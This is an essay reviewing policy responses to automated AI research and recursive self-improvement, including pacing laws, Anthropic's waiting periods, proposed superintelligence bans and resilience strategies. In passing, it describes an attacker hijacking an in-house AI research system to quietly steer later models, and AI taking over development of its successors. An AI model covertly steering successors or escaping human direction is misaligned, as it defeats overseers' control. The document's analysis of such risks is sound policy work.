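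Governments could respond without imposing a pause. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that governments set thresholds for dangerous levels of automation. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and chips from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that even this would do more good than harm, but they argue that it will be impossible unless governments prepare now.

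### Work that has to start early

Under deep uncertainty, when people can't agree on the probabilities or even on the right model, they can look for policies that do reasonably well in every plausible future. Sarma and colleagues take this approach to automated AI research. They point out that AI systems doing research inside a company can already reach its most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who took over one of these systems could quietly influence how the company's later systems develop. Protecting against this would be worthwhile even if AI progress stalled now.

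Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, use stricter criteria. A measure has to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and either cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger never appears. It also mustn't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. The group's full list includes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US government's centre for testing AI, and faster work on technology for verifying agreements between countries that don't trust each other. Funding the verification work is a good example of buying an option, because a government loses only the research budget if it never needs a treaty, and it couldn't invent the technology in a week if it did.

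Forethought argues that people can't leave all the remaining problems to superintelligent advisers, because some problems will arrive before the advisers do and some solutions work only if people start on them beforehand. The clearest example of such a solution is an agreement to share power. Countries and companies have most reason to sign one while none of them knows who will be ahead, and the eventual leader may see no reason to sign. Forethought also suggests spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, making the people who control AI development more accountable, and starting to design laws for new questions such as the rights of digital beings.

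Some of these proposals would be more useful than others if progress stalled. Accountability for powerful companies would be useful in any case. Laws about digital beings might be decades early, and laws written too early can be hard to change. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* opposes setting safety standards for advanced models now, mainly because its author doubts that policymakers could design good ones. That is a reason to begin with reporting and building expertise, which would also improve later standards.

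### Slowdown, ban or resilience

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures. Progress could stall, it could keep compounding while people still set the direction, or AI could take over the development of its successors. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks current evidence points to the second future. It said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification matters because a developer that secretly continued might take the lead, but it is difficult because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo.

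Amodei's later plan is more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable but called for legal limits on the speed of self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait and block models that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

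The waiting period would set a minimum generation time, so rounds couldn't keep getting shorter indefinitely. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most about four rounds a year. But the rule wouldn't limit how much each round achieved, and the company could keep working with its older models while it waited.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. He supposes that a runaway process might need six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, and only the longer version would come close to that.

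A slowdown of this kind makes sense if acceleration would last long enough to be dangerous but people could still make it safe with more time. The explosion need not be endless, and if progress stalled, the waits would do little harm. The weakest assumption is that the extra time would be enough to make acceleration safe. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. If he is wrong, a few months between models would only delay a disaster.

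*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and that Casar responded to Amodei's plan by saying that laws are better than blog posts. Casar has also called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026).

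A ban on superintelligence could be justified even without an intelligence explosion, since slower progress might eventually produce the same systems. A ban on AI self-improvement makes most sense if the feedback loop would make AI dangerous faster than anyone could respond. If the loop would soon stall, the ban would block useful research and add little safety.

The narrower ban would also need to define recursive self-improvement, because companies disagree about what counts, according to the Los Angeles Times. A ban on any use of AI to improve AI would outlaw how companies already work. A ban on self-improvement without people would cover something that no company has disclosed doing, so it would disrupt little today and would become a serious constraint only if full automation came within reach. Even *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI and opposes broad restrictions, supports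 laws that keep people in real control of AI development. Congress could repeal either ban, but only if enough of its members agreed that the danger had passed.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) expects rapid progress to continue and takes automated AI research seriously, but doesn't assume that it leads to superintelligence. It argues that how quickly AI's effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on AI's capabilities. It therefore recommends reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which it calls the most neglected defence. RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) reaches a similar position from military strategy. It recommends preparing the United States to withstand shocks whatever course AI takes, rather than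 trying to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down.

Resilience is useful in all three cases, including a stall, because today's AI already causes problems. Its usefulness depends less than that of the other policies on whether the explosion would last, but it does depend on how fast the explosion would be. An early model of Anthropic's Mythos series found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and Anthropic says the speed at which people can fix such flaws now limits defence. If attackers' abilities doubled every few months while repairs still took a year, a resilience programme would fall further and further behind unless defenders could automate the repairs.
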